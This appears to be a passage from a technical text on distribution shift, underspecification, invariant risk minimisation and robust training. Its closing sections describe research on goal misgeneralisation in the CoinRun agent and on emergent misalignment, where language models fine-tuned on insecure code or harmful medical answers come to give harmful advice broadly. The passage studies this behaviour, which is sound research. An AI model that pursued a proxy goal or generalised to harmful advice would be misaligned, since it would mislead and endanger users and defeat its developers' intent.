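Suppose model A has losses of 2, 3 and 4 on three batches. A model with losses of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 is worse by 0.5 on every batch, so $r=1$. A model with losses of 1, 3 and 5 has its losses in the same order, but $r$ is 0.8 because they vary twice as much. An ordinary correlation would be 1 in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights using six optimisers, including Adam, Muon and Lion. All runs started from the same weights and used the same web text in the same order. After 2,000 steps, the agreement between Adam and each of the other five was above 0.95, even in the worst of ten repetitions. At 10,000 steps, Muon's loss was about 0.07 lower than Adam's on every batch. The pattern also held for Adam and Muon in models of up to 4.5 billion weights, and for moderate changes to the architecture.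 It did not hold between a model of normal width and one twelve times narrower.

Changing the training text had a much larger effect. When one model trained on web text and the other on academic papers or computer code, agreement stayed below 0.95 throughout, even if both used Adam.

Much of the agreement between models may come from how predictable each passage is, given what the training text covers. That would also explain why a different training source changes the pattern while a different optimiser does not. Zhang and colleagues argue that the text itself can account for hardly any of the loss, because a model trained on a single held-out example can reduce its loss to about 0.001, compared with about 3.5 for the pretrained models. This argument is not convincing. A model trained on one coin toss can predict that toss perfectly, but every model that has learned that the coin is fair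 will have a loss of 0.69 on it.

Two models' losses can also agree closely and still differ meaningfully. After 2,000 steps, the variance of the gap between two models' losses was below 5% of the variance of the losses, so the gap's standard deviation could still be up to 22% of theirs. If batch losses had a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap's could be almost 0.09 across batches, several times the typical benefit of Nexus.

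### Whether the findings conflict

The reported Nexus results are inconsistent with invariance that is exact and holds for all text. Under such invariance, the gap in loss between two models would be constant. If their average losses were equal, the gap would be zero, and they would assign the same probability to every token in a benchmark answer. But the largest Nexus model's advantage over AdamW was 0.004 on pretraining text, 0.001 on one programming benchmark and 0.086 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

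The invariance that Zhang and colleagues observed is approximate and strongest on text like the training text. Models trained on web text agreed less when tested on academic papers and code, though their agreement generally rose during training. The invariance did not emerge clearly on random strings of tokens. Benchmark questions are also unlike most web text, so a gap that varies between benchmarks is compatible with these results. Zhang and colleagues did not test an optimiser designed to make gradients agree.

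The two studies support each other for standard optimisers. Chen and colleagues plotted the average benchmark loss against the pretraining loss during training, and the curves for Adam and Muon almost coincided. Muon did better on benchmarks because it reached a lower pretraining loss.

Two models can have the same loss on every token and still not be interchangeable. Any two models at the lowest possible loss compute the true probabilities, so their losses are identical on every token that can occur. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the normally trained transformer and the table of probabilities were within 0.008 of the lowest possible loss, yet the accuracy of classifiers trained on their representations differed by almost 19 points.

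Fine-tuning also starts from a model's weights, not just the probabilities they produce. Zhang and colleagues compared Adam and Muon models at the same held-out loss and found that their weights, identical at the start, had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 by Adam's 4,000th step. Such models could respond differently to further training, and comparing their pretraining losses would not reveal this. The invariance study also tested weight decay only up to 0.1, the lowest of the three settings in the table above, so it does not bear directly on the reversal Han and colleagues found.

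## When the data met in use differ from the training data

Models with equal loss on text like their training text can differ on other text. The guarantees of ERM don't rule this out, because they apply only to new examples from the distribution that produced the training data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then applied to a new user, who receives different email. This difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use is called distribution shift.

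### Where the proofs use a single distribution

Suppose the training examples come from $D$ and the new ones from $D'$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training loss of a fixed model still approaches $L_D(h)$, but the user cares about $L_{D'}(h)$. Uniform convergence has the same limitation, and so does the stability proof, because its fresh example must come from the same distribution as the sample. A test set drawn from $D$ also estimates $L_D(h)$, and more data from $D$ only makes that estimate more precise.

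Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a classifier trained on photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. Suppose that half the animals are cows, that every cow in the training distribution stands on grass and that every camel stands on sand. One rule classifies by the animal's shape and another by the background. These are their risks, with invented numbers for the shifts:

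| Distribution | Risk of the shape rule | Risk of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of cows on sand, 20% of camels on grass | 0 | 0.30 |
| All cows on sand, all camels on grass | 0 | 1 |

The two rules agree on every photograph the training distribution can produce, so both minimise the empirical risk at any sample size. The rule that training returns depends on the optimiser's implicit bias.

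ERM can also favour the misleading cue because it predicts the training labels better than the reliable one. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a rule based on shape is right about 85% of the time both in training and after the shift, while colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and only 2% afterwards. The model trained by ERM reaches nearly 99% accuracy in training and 14% after the shift. More data from the training distribution would not help, because the model with the lowest population risk on that distribution relies on colour.

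### A bound with one term that needs new labels

Ben-David and colleagues bound the risk on new data for yes-or-no classifiers. For any two models in the class, compare the probability that they disagree under $D$ with the probability that they disagree under $D'$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between these probabilities over all pairs. Then every model in the class satisfies

$$L_{D'}(h)\le L_D(h)+\Delta+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in H}\big[L_D(g)+L_{D'}(g)\big].$$

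The term $\Delta$ is a distance between the two distributions, and $\lambda$ measures how well a single model can serve both.

The proof takes a model $g$ that attains the minimum in $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong, either $g$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $L_{D'}(h)$ is at most $L_{D'}(g)$ plus the probability under $D'$ that $h$ and $g$ disagree. Moving from $D'$ to $D$ changes that probability by at most $\Delta$. Under $D$, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $L_D(h)+L_D(g)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

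If the class contains only the shape rule and the background rule, then $\Delta=0.30$, because the two rules never disagree in training but disagree on 30% of photographs after the milder shift. The shape rule is always right, so $\lambda=0$. The bound is therefore 0.30 for both rules, and a user cannot tell from it which one training has returned. It equals the background rule's error after the shift but is far too high for the shape rule, which makes no errors.

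One can estimate $\Delta$ from unlabelled data, because whether two models disagree on an input does not depend on the correct label. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from those met in use, and treat its success as a sign that the two distributions are far apart. For a class of VC dimension 10, their allowance for sampling error is about 0.07 with a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

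We cannot estimate $\lambda$ from unlabelled data alone, however much we have, because it includes a risk on the new distribution, and measuring that risk requires labels. Suppose two new users receive the same mix of email as the existing users, 30% of it newsletters. The first agrees with the existing users that newsletters are spam, but the second wants to read them. The unlabelled email has the same distribution for both, so $\Delta=0$. But a filter that classifies newsletters correctly for the existing users misclassifies them for the second user, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.30 for that user, while it can be 0 for the first.

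A moderate number of labels from the new setting can be more useful than the bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 labelled examples are enough to estimate an already trained model's risk in that setting to within 0.043, with 95% confidence. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on data from both settings by minimising a weighted average of the two empirical risks. The best weight depends on the distance between the distributions and on the size of each sample.

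Training a network to represent old and new inputs similarly can make $\Delta$ small, but it can also raise $\lambda$. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that such matching often aligns the backgrounds or colours of the two sets of images instead of the objects in them. In its tests, some methods of this kind did worse than plain ERM.

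### Models that differ only in their random seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions. The cow example is a case of this, but the simulation with the 98% colour cue is not, because its training data favour the wrong model and every run should fail in the same way.

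An epidemic forecast is a simple example of how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/T$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $T$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values $\beta=0.3$ and $T=10$ fit the early case counts as well as $\beta=0.7$ and $T=2$ do, because both pairs give a growth rate of 0.2. With the first pair, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%.

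To look for the same ambiguity in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed between runs. They tested all 50 models on ordinary test images, strongly corrupted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs, in points |
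|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The runs' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger data set, was far more accurate on pixelated images (55.5%) and varied less between runs. On images with altered contrast, however, its accuracy varied more than ResNet-50's, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

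These figures also show that the seed accounts for only a small part of the damage. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the spread between runs, so most of the failure is common to all 50 models. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed produces only a few of the models a procedure could return. Developers also choose the batch size, learning rate and optimiser, and Adam's greater resistance to misleading cues suggests that such choices can matter more than the seed.

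D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times, from different random starting weights, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They then tested the ten models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' scores varied more on these 287 images than on the 3,712 images in the ordinary test set. A smaller test set makes scores vary more by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. For two of the models, the predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies about equally well on all four familiar camera types, but not on the new one.

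A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records may rely on the times at which blood tests were ordered. Doctors order tests at certain times of day for routine checks and at other times for patients who need close monitoring, so the timing is a clue to the patient's condition, but it also depends on the hospital's habits, which may change. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using three network designs and five seeds each. On ordinary data their scores lay between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale of 100. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, the scores fell and spread out. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary data, so removing an unreliable cue does not have to reduce accuracy when the problem is underspecification.

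Pretraining can leave the same kind of ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each model associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

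### Minimising the loss of the worst group

If the average over the training data hides a failure, one can minimise something else. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into groups and minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(h,z_i),$$

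where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. A low value guarantees a low training loss on every mixture of the groups, whatever their proportions in later use.

One image classification task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so ERM puts little weight on classifying them correctly if the model cannot fit all the training images.

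Large networks can fit everything, however, and then the new objective changes little. A model with zero loss on every example has the lowest possible average loss and the lowest possible worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large weights, 1,000 times stronger than usual, which prevented a perfect fit:

| Penalty | Objective | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training accuracy | Worst group, test accuracy |
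|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | ERM | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Usual | Worst group | 94.7% | 100% | 41.1% |
| Strong | ERM | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong | Worst group | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With the usual penalty, the problem was a large generalisation gap for blond men, which neither objective addresses. The strong penalty reduced that gap, and only then did it matter which examples the model fitted poorly. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

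The argument from zero loss does not explain all the results. In a second task, Waterbirds, the network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matches the type of bird. Both objectives gave 100% training accuracy in every group, but the worst group's test accuracy was 76.9% with the new objective and 60.0% with ERM. The two training procedures presumably reached different minimisers.

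This method requires someone to know the misleading cue in advance and label the training examples by it. The training data must also contain examples where the cue is misleading. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but the cow example has no cows on sand, so a rule that uses only the background also has zero loss on its worst group.

### Predictors that hold in every environment

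Arjovsky and colleagues instead use information about the source of each training example. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another, but the association between cows and their shape is the same in both. A developer who pools the photographs loses the evidence that the association with grass varies by country.

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once. A small regression problem shows what this means. Let $x_1$ be a cause of $y$ and $x_2$ an effect:

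$$y=x_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad x_2=y+\text{noise of variance }1,$$

where $x_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Least squares gives these weights:

| Inputs used | Weights for $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights for $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

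Only the rule that uses $x_1$ alone has the same weight in both environments. ERM on the pooled data puts more than 0.9 of the weight on $x_2$, and its predictions become arbitrarily bad in a new environment where something else sets $x_2$. Minimising the loss of the worst environment has the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this minimises some weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimising any such average also puts more than 0.9 of the weight on $x_2$.

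An invariant rule can have a higher error than one that is not invariant if the data never shift. In the first environment, the rule that uses only $x_1$ has an expected squared error of 10, while the rule that uses both inputs has an error of 0.91.

Checking whether a classifier is optimal in every environment would require a separate optimisation at each step. The practical version of IRM adds a penalty to the training losses instead:

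$$\sum_e L_e(h)+\mu\sum_e\Big(\frac{d}{dc}L_e(c\,h)\Big|_{c=1}\Big)^2.$$

Here $L_e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $c$ multiplies the model's output, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in one environment, the model is not optimal there and the penalty is positive.

A model with zero penalty may still not be invariant, because scaling is only one of many ways to change a model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives simple environments with two binary inputs where the practical version of invariant risk minimisation finds a worse predictor than ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers linear models and requires more environments as the number of inputs grows.

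### How hard ERM is to beat

Evidence for such methods often came from researchers comparing their own method with a weakly tuned baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight alternatives under equal conditions, on seven image data sets divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each run held out one domain for testing and trained on the others. Every method got 20 random settings of its tuning parameters, and the researchers repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

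| Objective | Average accuracy on seven data sets | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Worst group | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

The results in the first two columns come from tuning on held-out data from the training domains. The best of the eight alternatives to ERM averaged 67.2%. However the methods were tuned, none beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point.

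Arjovsky and colleagues designed the Colored MNIST data set to show the value of invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The shape of a handwritten digit predicts the label 75% of the time. Its colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. ERM follows colour when the two disagree, because colour is the better predictor on the pooled training data. IRM had a clear advantage on this data set only when the researchers tuned it on the test domain, which a developer cannot do before a shift happens. Tuning on held-out data from the training environments selects the settings that rely most on colour, which is the reliance IRM is meant to remove.

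These results do not contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, who defined groups by combining the label with the misleading cue and included every group in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated whole domains as groups and tested on a domain left out of training.

The finding has mostly held up. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video and sound, and concluded that eight specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. Some of the gains look larger than that. On one set of kitchen videos the best method reached 68.1% and ERM 63.0%, and in diagnosing motor faults the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. But no method was reliably good, and one that ranked first in two of the four comparisons on kitchen videos did worse than ERM on motors. A network trained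 directly on the new motor conditions reached 99.9%, so even the best method closed less than a third of the gap between ERM and that network.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026) found that no alternative objective did significantly better than ERM overall. A refined version of ERM came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that could be due to chance.

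Some researchers report larger gains. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports an improvement from 47.8% to 53.7% on photographs of wild animals from different locations, and from 44.0% to 47.5% on DomainNet, the largest of the seven data sets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports gains from making the gradients of different domains agree, an idea related to Nexus, which slightly lowered language models' loss on out-of-distribution text. But those gains come from tuning on the test domain, which also gave IRM its advantage on Colored MNIST.

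*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed record of replacements for ERM. They tend to help when the misleading cue is simple and changes strongly between environments, as in Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and the hair-colour task. The shifts between photographs and sketches are subtler and involve many features at once, so it is harder to identify what should stay the same.

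Better pretraining has raised accuracy on some of these data sets more than new training objectives have. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 85.7% in 2020. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ERM reached 98.59% by training only a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. A variant that also used information about each image's domain got the same score. A likely reason is that CLIP's pretraining data already included many drawings and paintings, so the test domain was no longer new to it.

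Models pretrained on varied data can still rely on misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best vision-language model tested scored 37.9% on questions about images with such cues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method in this field, including ERM, assumes that something stays the same between training and use, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

### The agent that runs past the coin

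AI safety researchers study a version of the two-cue problem in which a system acts instead of classifying. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal.

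This is reinforcement learning, not ERM. Training raises the agent's average reward, and the agent's actions determine which situations it meets, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples and the sample-size bounds for ERM do not apply directly. But the same ambiguity arises, because "go to the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward on every training level, just as the shape rule and the background rule had the same risk on every training photograph. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it for reaching the coin and never for reaching the wall, so checking the reward would not have revealed the problem.

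Adding more levels of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. The standard agent in the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin on the right. Varying the coin's position does help. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became rarer as the researchers placed the coin at random more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins placed anywhere else. Even this small variation made "go to the right end" an unreliable way to earn the reward.

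### Narrow and general changes in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model can leave a similar choice open. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a helpful model on harmful answers to medical questions. The model could learn to give harmful answers only about medicine or about everything. The two changes fit the training data equally well, because the data contain no questions on other subjects.

Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples often changes its behaviour more generally. A model fine-tuned on insecure computer code, for example, may also give harmful answers in unrelated areas, which they call emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to give harmful advice in one area through either a narrow or a general change in behaviour, and that ordinary training favours the general one. As in CoinRun, the model's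 behaviour outside the training data depended on the tendencies of the training procedure, because the data were consistent with more than one behaviour.

A very small change to a model is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced it in a 14-billion-weight model by training only small added components in nine layers, as reported in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Different harmful data sets also seem to lead to similar changes. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that the weight changes from several such data sets point in relatively similar directions. This similarity is more likely if the model learned the same general behaviour from each data set than if it learned a separate narrow behaviour from each.

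*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one data set. None improved the model's behaviour outside the area covered by that data set while keeping training loss similar or lower. The result may not hold for other models or data sets, and changes to training other than the schedule might still succeed.

Mixing harmless examples from other subjects into the fine-tuning data is the counterpart of moving the coin, because the general change then no longer fits the data. Studies disagree about whether this prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, in which longer prompts substantially change the amount of misalignment measured.
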